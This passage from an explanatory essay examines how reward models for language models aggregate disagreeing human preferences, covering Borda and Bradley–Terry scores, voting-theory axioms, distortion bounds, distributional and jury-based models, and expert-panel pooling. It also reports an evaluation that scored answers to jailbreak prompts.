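average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over rivals z of P(y preferred to z)

The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher fitted score. With many answers, there are more vote shares than scores to adjust, so the fitted model generally matches only these averages, not each vote share.

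### How a third answer changes the winner

Suppose there are two groups of annotators. Each person's utility for an answer, from 0 to 1, measures how much they value it, and everyone votes for the answer they value more.

| Answer | Utility, group 1 (60%) | Utility, group 2 (40%) | Mean utility | Borda score, A and B only | Borda score, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
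| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | n/a | 0.2 |

A beats B by 60 to 40, although B has nearly twice the mean utility. Group 1 hardly cares which it gets and group 2 cares a great deal, but every vote has the same weight. If the developers compare only A and B, the Borda rule picks A.

Now they add C. A also beats C by 60 to 40, so A's Borda score stays at 0.6. But everybody prefers B to C, which raises B's average to (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. B now wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

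If all three pairs come up equally often, B's fitted Bradley–Terry score is 0.305 higher than A's. The model then predicts that B beats A 57.6% of the time, although 60% of annotators chose A. It also predicts that A beats C 77.6% of the time (the true figure is 60%) and that B beats C 82.4% of the time (the true figure is 100%). These predictions give the correct average win rate for each answer, even though all three are wrong.

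Majority labels would have made A the winner instead. Halpern and colleagues point out that replacing each vote share with the majority's choice before fitting produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two contests, B one and C none. In the 6–4 example, by contrast, the majority and distribution targets both put A first and differed only in the size of its lead.

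Which answer should win depends on the standard. B has the highest average utility, which the economist John Harsanyi argued is how an impartial person would judge. Under majority rule, the winner is A, because it is the first choice of 60% of people and beats each rival. Averaging utilities assumes that one person's 0.5 is worth the same as another's, which votes can't establish.

The Borda rule doesn't reliably find the answer with the higher mean, either. If we replace C with an answer D that group 1 values at 0.55 and group 2 at 0.5, both groups rank D between A and B. B loses to D by 60 to 40, so its Borda score stays at 0.4 and A wins. With both C and D as candidates, A and B tie at 0.6. Adding one paraphrase of C then makes B win, while adding one of D instead makes A win.

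This is a practical worry because the candidates usually come from a language model, which produces many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each candidate by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so that near-copies share their influence. Somebody still has to choose how to measure the distance between two answers, and that choice affects the weights.

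Annotators can also exploit the rule. If the members of group 1 falsely say they prefer C to B, B's Borda score falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and their favourite, A, wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voting theorists have long known of this weakness. The risk seems small with paid annotators who don't know one another, and larger if a company learns from feedback from users who can organise.

### When the score tracks average utility

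Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking and the average-utility ranking coincide if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random noise to every answer. A single score is therefore a reasonable summary when annotators share one view but apply it imprecisely. The two rankings can differ when hidden context matters more for some answers than for others.

Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The information slightly annoys them but is extremely valuable to the minority who qualify. When the chatbot is trained on users' votes, it learns to leave the information out.

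A Borda score uses only positions in each person's ranking. It is equivalent to replacing each annotator's utility for an answer with its percentile among all the answers, then averaging the percentiles. An answer that one annotator finds somewhat better than the rest can therefore get the same percentile as an answer that another finds life-changing. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that ignoring strength of preference may sometimes be an advantage, since a system that deferred to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

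The researchers tested the effect of hidden context on a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They trained one preference model on only the helpfulness votes, one on only the harmlessness votes, and one on both, without labels showing which votes were which. They then had the models score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7%, and the combined model 25.1%. On ordinary prompts, the three models picked the more helpful answer 72.6%, 49.5% and 68.2% of the time, respectively.

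The combined model had kept most of its skill at judging helpfulness and acquired only part of the caution. Any method that blends two criteria into one number might land somewhere in between, so the result is better evidence of a hidden conflict than of the Borda rule in particular. (Their own remedy gives each answer a range of scores instead of one.)

### Reversing a unanimous preference

In the idealised setting, an answer that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher score, because its Borda score is higher. Real preference models also have to score answers nobody has judged, so they compute all scores from shared parameters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that the answer everyone prefers may then not get the higher score.

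"Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" studies linear rewards, which score each answer by a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. It tests them against two axioms, or minimum requirements, from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a linear reward can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the fitted scores follow that ranking. Fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any loss from a broad family of convex functions, can violate both axioms.

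To make their construction concrete, let the features be length and warmth, both measured relative to an answer c, which has 0 for each. Answer b has length 1 and warmth 1, and answer a has length 2 and warmth 1. Group 1, with 60% of the annotators, likes length and warmth equally, so it ranks a first, then b, then c. Group 2 wants short answers and doesn't care about warmth, so it ranks them in reverse.

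All three pairs therefore split 60 to 40, and the best fit spaces the scores evenly, with a highest and c lowest. But a and b differ by one unit of length, while b and c differ by one unit of length and one of warmth, so the two gaps can be equal only if the weight on warmth is zero. The fitted weights are about 0.27 for length and exactly 0 for warmth, even though group 1 likes warmth and nobody objects to it.

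Suppose a new answer is slightly shorter than c, at −0.1, and warmer, at 0.2. Group 1 prefers it to c because the warmth outweighs the lost length, and group 2 prefers it because it is shorter. The model scores it −0.027 and c 0, so it ranks c higher even though both groups prefer the new answer. Adding such pairs to the training data doesn't always fix this. Ge and colleagues add a near-copy of every answer, so that the annotators vote on a pair like this, and the fitted model still ranks it wrongly. The two answers are so similar that a mistake about them hardly affects the loss.

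Ge and colleagues prove that majority labels don't help, because any linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair must sometimes violate Pareto optimality. They also offer a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top, trying answers in order of Copeland score and accepting one only if some linear reward could rank it there without contradicting a unanimous preference. Developers instead train reward models by minimising a loss.

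Real reward models are more flexible than a weighted sum, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that extra flexibility doesn't solve the problem by itself. Pareto optimality can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upwards and suitable limits on its parameters. For polynomials of degree 2, the construction needs only eight answers and three voters, two of whom have identical preferences. The third voter disagrees with them about every pair of answers except one, and the fitted score ranks that pair the opposite way from all three voters.

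Hollender and Kraiczy also find that linear rewards regain Pareto optimality if the compared answers differ in every possible direction equally often and always by the same distance. Covering all directions evenly is not enough if the distances vary, though developers could rescale them. Majority consistency can still fail under this condition, but it is less clearly desirable. If a little under half the voters favour one direction and the rest favour another, majority consistency requires the score to follow the larger group completely, then switch to the other as soon as a few people change sides. A blend of the two directions may be more sensible.

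In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) add a separate correction to each answer's linear score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies both axioms. The corrections exist only for answers in the dataset, so a developer scoring new answers has to use the linear part alone. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On real preference data about deliberation, that linear part produced 16.12% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit, but most of the violations remained. The three researchers also found an incorrect value in the proof by Ge and colleagues, which they say can be corrected without affecting the result.

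These theorems show that failures are possible but give little indication of how common they are. The linear analysis also holds features fixed, while large reward models learn them during training. Unanimous preferences are also rare in a large group of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In that case, an answer that is better on every principle could still score lower.

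### How much average utility the votes can lose

Violating an axiom might harm people very little or a lot. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the harm as lost utility. They divide the best average utility any language model could achieve by the average utility a training method delivers, and call the worst case of this ratio the method's distortion. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average. When the developers in the example compare only A and B, they get an average utility of 0.36 instead of 0.66, a ratio of 1.83.

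In their analysis, people vote with some randomness. Someone who values answers x and y at u(x) and u(y) chooses x with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where a larger β means that votes follow utilities more strictly. Because of this randomness, vote shares reflect how strong preferences are. At β = 5, group 1 would choose A over B only 62% of the time, since they barely prefer it, while group 2 would choose B 99% of the time. B would win overall by 62 to 38. If β is very large, even a faint preference produces a nearly certain vote, so vote shares no longer show how strong it is.

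But randomness can't reveal everything. Suppose 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. At β = 5, the special answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and so do all the others. Its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08, but the votes look like coin tosses. With one comparison from each person, no method can tell which answer is the special one. Gölz and colleagues use populations like this to prove that, when there are many possible answers, every method has a distortion of at least:

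(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This number is about 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. The distortion of the Borda rule is provably at most the square of this number (6.4 at β = 5 and 25 at β = 10), and provably grows at least as fast as β when β is large. The same results apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes.

These figures assume that the language model is free to move to the top-scoring answer. In practice RLHF keeps it close to its starting point, and the worst case then becomes far worse, growing exponentially with β. The proof uses three answers. Most people love c, and nearly all the comparisons pit c against one of the others. A tiny minority loves b, so b beats c slightly more often than a does and gets a higher score than a, even though a is much better than b on average. This wouldn't matter if the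 language model could produce c, but the starting model almost never does, and RLHF can't move it far enough to change that. That leaves a and b, and RLHF favors b because of its higher score.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by not using a score. It searches for a policy, a way of choosing answers that may involve chance, that no other permitted policy would beat on average in a head-to-head vote. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum, however tight the limit on movement. This guarantee covers the worst case, so another method can still do better in a particular case. In the three-answer example, where votes involve no chance, Nash learning picks A because it beats both rivals, and delivers 0.36, while the Borda rule picks B and delivers 0.66.

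Some groups may also get poor results even when the average is good. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to many overlapping groups at once by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. The paper tests this method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person in the training data and six groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. The worst-off group's average distortion was 1.08 with this method, 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, and 1.12 with the four coffees served at random. Learning one policy for everyone raised average utility across the population but left several groups worse off than no learning at all. Choosing among four coffees is very different from training a language model, and the method needs to know each user's groups.

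Much of the loss comes from asking each person for a single choice. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that two comparisons per annotator can be enough, under certain assumptions, to work out the mix of preferences in a population. The time a person takes to decide also gives some indication of how strongly they feel. Written reasons can show this more directly. If people in group 2 write that A is useless to them, and people in group 1 write that they see little difference between A and B, an observer who reads the comments has a reason to prefer B that isn't available from the 60–40 vote.

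## Should a preference model predict the whole spread of views?

When ten annotators split six to four, storing only the majority's choice loses the size of the split. A developer who stores the split still knows which answer the majority chose, and can decide later whether to follow the majority, serve both groups, or ask users what they want.

Majority labels can also make a model look better than it is. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier for toxic online comments whose AUROC falls from a near-perfect 0.95 to 0.73 when the test accounts for people outside the majority. Many of its apparent successes were cases where it agreed with the largest group.

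### Shares, means and variances

The simplest way to keep the split is to train on vote shares as soft labels. Fang and colleagues compared this with majority labels on several datasets, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (lower is better). On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, vote shares did better than majority labels after training on MultiPref (0.236 against 0.295) and on HelpSteer3 (0.267 against 0.285). But a model that always predicted 50% would score 0.25, so none of these models predicted people's choices well. On RewardBench, however, majority labels did better than vote shares after training on MultiPref (0.194 against 0.209).

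A Bradley–Terry model can only express disagreement by moving two scores closer together. A small gap might therefore mean that everyone finds the answers about equally good, or that half the annotators love A and the other half love B. Mean–variance models try to separate these cases by predicting two numbers for each answer, an average value r and a standard deviation s that measures how much people's valuations differ. The model assumes that valuations follow a normal distribution, which gives:

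P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Training adjusts both numbers until the predicted probabilities fit the votes.

However, votes can't determine the scale of the means and standard deviations, because multiplying all of them by the same number never changes a prediction. For example, a 60% share requires the expression inside Φ to be 0.253. That means a gap of 0.36 between the means if both standard deviations are 1, or 1.07 if both are 3. Fang and colleagues found that without further information, the fitted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the model had not really separated quality from disagreement.

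Their remedy is to add two coarse labels for each answer, showing whether its value exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the probability of passing each threshold. Then s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁. Suppose the low threshold, "acceptable", is 0 and the high one, "good", is 1:

| | Acceptable or better | Good | Mean | Standard deviation | 10th percentile |
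|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer E | 84% | 50% | 1 | 1 | −0.28 |
| Answer F | 69% | 50% | 1 | 2 | −1.56 |

The two answers are equally good on average, but people disagree more about F.

With these extra labels, a small Llama model trained on MultiPref reached up to 82.1% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for a mean–variance model without them. It also remained stable under PPO, while the version without them soon degraded. But the labels came from another reward model or from a language model acting as judge, so some of the improvement may come from that stronger model's ability to identify good answers. A single judge's scores also don't directly measure how much people differ.

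### When opinions form two camps

A mean and a variance describe a single cluster of ratings, so they poorly represent a group where half the people rate an answer 0 and half rate it 4. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Reward Models* that such divisions are common. When several people rated the helpfulness of a HelpSteer2 response from 0 to 4, their ratings formed separate clusters for 28% of responses, and 24% of responses received both low and high ratings.

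They therefore built a reward model that can predict a distribution of any shape. During training, a small network receives a real rating mixed with random noise and learns to predict the noise. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes noise in ten steps, leaving one plausible rating. Repeating this 32 times produces a spread of ratings that may have several peaks.

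For helpfulness, the predicted ratings would have to move by 0.80 points on average to match the real distribution, compared with 1.03 points if every response were given the same overall distribution of ratings. For correctness, the model did better on this measure but slightly worse on two others. It predicted several peaks for 63% of the responses that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings were within a point of each other. A second predicted peak is therefore only weak evidence that annotators were split into two groups.

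### Estimating disagreement from a single vote

All these methods work best with several votes or ratings per item, and many datasets have only one. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, estimate the missing disagreement with a language model. They ask Llama 3 ten times which of two answers is better, with enough randomness for its replies to vary, and convert the replies into a margin:

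m = |number of replies for A − 5| / 5

The margin is 0 for an even split, 0.2 for 6–4 and 1 for a unanimous result. The annotator's original choice remains the label, and the loss becomes:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

A unanimous pair now needs a score gap 0.8 larger than a 6–4 pair to reach the same loss. When the two scores are equal, the slope of the loss is 0.73 for the unanimous pair and 0.55 for the 6–4 pair, so training separates the unanimous pair faster. But both losses keep falling as the gap widens, so the margin, unlike a soft label, doesn't set a gap at which training should stop pushing the scores apart.

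Padmakumar and colleagues tested the method on 150 pairs. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, and the researchers compared the average estimate with the reward model's prediction. For prompts with several good answers, the margin raised the correlation from 0.572 to 0.626. For prompts with one correct answer it made almost no difference (0.802 against 0.799), and the correlation fell on two of the six source datasets. The test relies on three people's guesses about how a population would vote, not on actual votes. The margin has a similar weakness, because ten replies from one language model reflect that model's uncertainty, which may not match how divided people are. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for using language models in this way is mixed.

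### A set of reward functions that votes like the population

Another approach keeps several complete scoring rules instead of one score with a spread around it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), train an ensemble of reward models, each with a weight, and let every model vote for the answer it scores higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if its weighted vote matches the annotators' vote on every pair. It is ε-calibrated if:

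average of (ensemble's share for A − annotators' share for A)² ≤ ε

On the 6–4 comparison, a single reward model that ranks A higher has a squared error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Two equally weighted models that rank different answers higher have a squared error of 0.01. Giving the model that ranks A higher a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4 reduces the error to zero.

Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable, so the researchers add one model at a time. They train the first on the vote shares. If it votes for A, the ensemble's share for A is 1 and the error is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. They train the next model on this error, which makes it more likely to vote for B, and then readjust all the weights. They prove that the number of models needed for a given accuracy depends on ε and not on the number of annotators.

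On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single all-or-nothing vote could, and the improvement levelled off at around six models. An all-or-nothing vote is fairly easy to beat, and the comparison doesn't account for the fact that a Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels can also predict a 60% vote share. The more distinctive result is that the models learned different preferences. In the MultiPref ensemble, the correlation between two models' rankings of the same answers ranged from −0.33 to 0.69.

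These tastes don't necessarily belong to real groups of people. Suppose half a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. The same happens if the halves rank them B, A, C and C, A, B. Nobody in the first population ranks B first, while half of the second does, but we can't tell the two populations apart from pairwise vote shares. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim only for an ensemble that reproduces the votes.

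A calibrated ensemble might also include an extreme reward model. The researchers prove that a developer can, without losing much calibration, remove models that disagree unusually often with the population. But this test can't distinguish an extreme view from an uncommon but correct one.

### Choosing a jury

If a dataset records who cast each vote, a developer can model each annotator separately. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced for classifying toxic comments, is based on this idea. They argue that a moderator rarely learns enough from the fact that 40% of people would call a comment toxic, and also needs to know who those people are and why they object.

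Their model predicts how a particular annotator would rate a comment from the comment's text and information about the annotator, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like. A moderator then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws juries of annotators who fit that description, averages each jury's predicted ratings, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

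Eighteen moderators of online communities each designed a jury. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the juries the dataset would have produced by default, and the verdict changed for 14% of comments. The choice of jury therefore matters, but there was no independent standard for judging whether the new verdicts were better. The average error in predicting an individual juror's rating was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

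*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) extends the idea to language models and to values that change over time. The method first learns a small set of shared scoring functions, then represents each annotator as a list of weights on them, which gives each annotator a personal reward model. When a user asks something, the language model drafts several answers, a jury of these reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As society changes, developers can add new jurors by learning only their weights, which takes few comparisons.

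The evidence so far comes from simulations. Freedman simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries by setting their weights on six moral dimensions, such as care, loyalty and purity. The fitted reward models ranked pairs of answers correctly 86% to 91% of the time. Juries drawn from one century elected the same answer under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, but mixed juries did so in only one of three. On a question about marriage, the mixed jury usually elected one answer under plurality and instant-runoff voting, and another under the Borda and Copeland rules. Developers most need a jury when jurors disagree, and the choice of voting rule therefore seems to matter most in those same cases.

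### When a split is a missing fact

Annotators sometimes disagree because they lack context about the request. Someone who asks why the sky is blue might be a physics student or a parent looking for words to use with a five-year-old. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), use a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen. A value judgement is basic if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. They think many preference labels are non-basic, so the right response to a split may be to find the missing circumstance instead of recording the percentage of annotators who chose each answer.

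Their method first states or infers a context, then scores the answers given that context. They show that the error in the final score gap is at most the error from misjudging preferences in the true context plus the error from guessing the context wrongly. If a model judges well once it knows the context, most of the remaining problem is identifying it.

To test the second step, they used GPT-4 to write prompts with two answers and two contexts, where each context favours a different answer. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One context calls for facts about nutrition and history, and the other for the effect on the food industry. An existing reward model chose correctly 51% of the time without context and 87% with it. Further training on similar examples raised this to 98.5%.

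Reward models may also ignore context without the extra training. When the researchers added an instruction to rate answers at random, the existing reward model still agreed with the ordinary preference 81% of the time on one dataset; the ideal was 50%. After the extra training, it agreed 54% of the time.

In another test, they invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 choose answers according to each. Their trained model predicted these choices 53% of the time with no profile, 76% with a profile inferred from 32 earlier choices, and 80% with the true profile. But GPT-4 wrote the contexts to be decisive and also made the choices, so real users are likely to be harder to predict.

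Context works well for the length-and-tone version of the running example, since the user may be in a hurry or may want a full explanation. It helps less when the annotators' judgements are basic. In the MultiPref question about physically disciplining a pet, an annotator who thinks such discipline is always wrong won't change their mind after learning more about the owner.

### A distribution doesn't choose an answer

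A language model usually has to send one reply. Knowing that people are split 60–40 doesn't determine what that reply should be, so predicting the whole spread of views postpones the choice. To use their model in standard RLHF, Wang and colleagues have to average their 32 sampled ratings into one number, which no longer shows the separate camps. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that even a nearly tied vote leads to a single answer if training maximises the score without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A few changed votes can then switch the output completely from A to B.

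A model could sample answers in proportion to their support, so that 60% of users get A and 40% get B. Voting theorists call this rule random dictatorship, because it is equivalent to picking one person at random and giving everyone that person's favourite. It protects against manipulation, since a group can't push its favourite answer above its own share of the population. Halpern and colleagues suggest it for creative work, where variety is valuable in itself.

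But proportional sampling makes sense only if every view in the distribution is acceptable to act on. In the wrong-date case, it would give 60% of users the answer with the mistake. In the length-and-tone case, if users share the annotators' tastes, sampling would please only 52% of them (0.6² + 0.4²), while always sending A would please 60%.

Proportional sampling also requires knowing what share of people rank each answer first. Pairwise votes may not determine these shares, but they do limit them. Everyone who ranks A first votes for A against every rival, so A's first-choice share can't exceed its lowest vote share. In the earlier example with three answers, A won 60% against both rivals, B won 40% against A, and C won nothing against B, so the limits are 60%, 40% and 0%. First-choice shares must add up to 100%, so here they must equal those limits. In the populations where every pair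 split 50–50, the limit is 50% for each answer, and many combinations are possible. Kim and colleagues therefore work from the whole set of possible shares and guarantee a weaker form of proportionality.

A system could instead offer several answers, or write one that describes the main views. This works well for a question about universal basic income, but it assumes that the user has the time and knowledge to choose, and that offering each option is harmless. If annotators disagree about whether to help with a dangerous request, showing a refusal next to a helpful answer still gives the user the help. An AI agent deciding whether to delete a file also has to pick one action.

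Personalisation gives each user the answer that suits them. This assumes that the system can learn the user's preferences and that the matter is the user's to decide. Users can decide how long an answer should be and what tone it should take, but not the date of an event or whether the system should help with a request that could harm someone else. Halpern and colleagues also worry that extreme personalisation could create echo chambers, which is one reason they prefer a small number of reward models.

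The jury methods produce a single answer by holding a vote among modelled annotators, but somebody must first decide who sits on the jury and how to count the votes. A jury that mirrors the annotators and votes by majority would choose A in both versions of the running example, as the majority label does.

Developers might also choose the answer that leaves the least satisfied group as well off as possible. In the earlier table of utilities, the least satisfied group gets 0 from A, 0.5 from B and 0 from C, so this rule picks B. The rule assumes that developers know the groups and can compare how strongly they feel. It also gives a tiny group as much influence as a large one, so the result depends heavily on which groups the developers recognise.

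A milder version scores an answer by a low percentile of its predicted ratings. In the table of answers E and F, this favours E, which divides people less. Fang and colleagues found that answers chosen by lower percentiles scored higher on a larger reward model. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from the mean and improved the choice of answer in all nine tests, but only by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. These tests measure the quality of the chosen answers, not whether fewer people are badly served.

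All five replies depend on a premise that the distribution doesn't contain, such as whose decision this is or which groups count. A supporter of the distribution target can fairly answer that a majority label also depends on such a premise, which is hidden in the choice of annotators. With a distribution, developers can at least state the premise openly and use different ones for a poem and a medical question. This is a good reason to keep the data, but somebody still has to make the judgement.

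### Mistakes that look like views

A model that accurately predicts the spread of votes also reproduces careless answers and factual errors. If four in ten annotators chose between two answers at random, each answer would get about two votes that express no opinion, and the model would learn to predict them. The evidence on repeated ratings suggests that such votes may be common.

The natural response is to filter out careless votes first, but in practice they are hard to tell from real views. Kraus and Kroll recommend that researchers start by working out how subjective a task is, because disagreement on a subjective task may be worth keeping.

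*Users as Annotators* (2025) does this by showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker language model. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answers more often, while casual users may pick either with equal probability. The method estimates how attentive each user is and keeps only the attentive users' labels. But a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style, perhaps because its answers are shorter, could look inattentive.

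In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to protect minority views by using annotators' backgrounds. Their statistical model assumes that each background group has its own correct label for an item. An annotator either gives their group's label or, with a probability that varies by annotator, answers without regard to it. Fitting the model estimates the groups' labels and the annotators' reliability together, so someone who often disagrees with the majority can still count as reliable if their own group agrees with them.

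In simulations with a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, the estimated reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true value. An older method that assumes one correct label for everyone reached 0.58. Small groups need many more labels, though. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its view 92% of the time, but at 10% even 15 labels were too few. On real data, filtering helped a model predict each group's ratings of politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues think people's views of offensiveness vary in ways the recorded groups don't capture. Their model would tend to treat such individual differences as noise.

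Filtering works best on random mistakes, and the mistake in the wrong-date case isn't random. If a developer records the six annotators who read for clarity as one group and the four fact-checkers as another, the statistical model will return A as the correct label for one group and B for the other. If the developer doesn't record the groups, the model may treat the fact-checkers as unreliable, as Dawid and Skene's method could. Ivey and colleagues mention a more demanding method by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, in which annotators explain their labels and then evaluate the explanations. Those explanations could expose the wrong date.

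## How do expert panels use an imagined impartial observer?

Expert panels also have to combine conflicting judgements, and some do it by asking what an impartial person would conclude from the discussion. A typical panel estimates a number that nobody has measured yet, such as how many patients a new drug will help. Each expert gives a probability distribution, which shows how likely they consider each possible value, but decision-makers usually want a single distribution.

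In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan describes two ways to combine experts' judgements. Mathematical aggregation applies a formula to their separate judgements, while behavioural aggregation has the experts talk and agree on a joint answer. O'Hagan asks whose belief the combined distribution is, which is hard to answer for either method. An agreed answer seems closer to a group belief than a formula's output does, but O'Hagan doubts that the group has any such belief if its members have merely compromised. For example, an expert who says 10% and another who says 50% can settle on 30% even though neither believes it.

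### Two ways to average

The question matters because people treat the combined distribution as a degree of belief. They update it on new evidence and use it to make decisions, and a formula for combining distributions can give inconsistent results when they do.

Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, describe the two usual formulas. Let f₁ to fₙ be the experts' distributions, and let w₁ to wₙ be weights that add up to 1. Linear pooling takes a weighted average:

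f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

Logarithmic pooling multiplies the distributions instead, with the weights as powers, and then rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

f(x) ∝ f₁(x)^w₁ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ

Suppose two equally weighted experts estimate how much the rate of a disease will rise:

| | Below 2% | 2% to 4% | Above 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Expert 2 | 1% | 19% | 80% |
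| Linear pool | 40.5% | 19% | 40.5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 24% | 52% | 24% |

The linear pool preserves the disagreement as two peaks. The logarithmic pool gives the highest probability to the middle range, which both experts thought unlikely. If each expert had given 0% instead of 1% to their least likely range, the logarithmic pool would have put 100% on the middle, because any range that one expert gives 0% also gets 0% in the pool. Williams and colleagues chose linear pooling for these reasons.

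But linear pooling has a problem too, because the order of updating and averaging can change its result. Suppose everyone learns that the rise can't be above 4%. If the experts update their own distributions and we then average them, the chance of a rise below 2% is 43%. If we average first and then update, it is 68%. The logarithmic pool gives 32% in either order, but its result can depend on how the outcomes are grouped. If we merge the two upper ranges into "above 2%" before pooling, its probability for "below 2%" drops from 24% to 17%, while the linear pool's stays at 40.5%.

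A coherent person's beliefs wouldn't depend on such choices. O'Hagan cites a 1985 paper by French, which proposed two reasonable consistency criteria and reported that no fixed pooling rule can satisfy both.

### Weights from questions with known answers

Both formulas need weights. The best-known way to set them is Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. The experts also answer "seed" questions from their field, whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. Experts who do well on these get more weight on the panel's main questions.

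Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain the scoring. For each seed question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, normally the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of their distribution. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With M seed questions, if p₁ to p₄ are these expected shares and s₁ to s₄ are the shares that actually occur, the calibration score is:

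calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2M × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ))

Here χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is approximately the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. The best possible score with ten questions is 0.83, when the intervals contain one, four, four and one of the true answers. An expert whose intervals contain three, two, two and three scores about 0.002, because six of the ten true answers fell outside the range that should contain nine in ten of them.

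An information score is higher for experts whose distributions are more concentrated. Each expert's weight is the product of the calibration and information scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Ordinary linear pooling then combines the experts' distributions using these weights.

Small differences in calibration scores mean little. Hanea and Nane give an example of two experts with identical 90% ranges on ten questions who score 0.83 and 0.39. The second expert's middle value was exactly right on four questions, and the method's way of assigning such ties to intervals lowered the score. Large differences are more informative, and they are common. Among 322 experts in past studies, 73% had a calibration score below 0.05.

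That is a strong argument against trusting every expert equally. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) measured how much different methods reduced prediction error relative to a plain average of the experts' medians. Taking the median of an equally weighted pool of the experts' distributions gave a 29% improvement, and weighting the experts by performance raised this to 58%. Other comparisons have found smaller gains from performance weights. Williams and colleagues cite one covering 48 datasets in which equal weights produced an error only 3% higher than Cooke's method did.

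O'Hagan cautions that these tests use some seed questions to predict others, so they don't directly measure accuracy on the questions the panel was convened to answer. He also doubts that people can judge a 5th or 95th percentile well. In a small experiment, he asked participants on a training course to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow Airport and give an upper limit for the journey time. Some had to be 95% confident of the limit and others "almost sure". Both groups gave about 90 minutes on average, which suggests that they treated the two instructions as the same.

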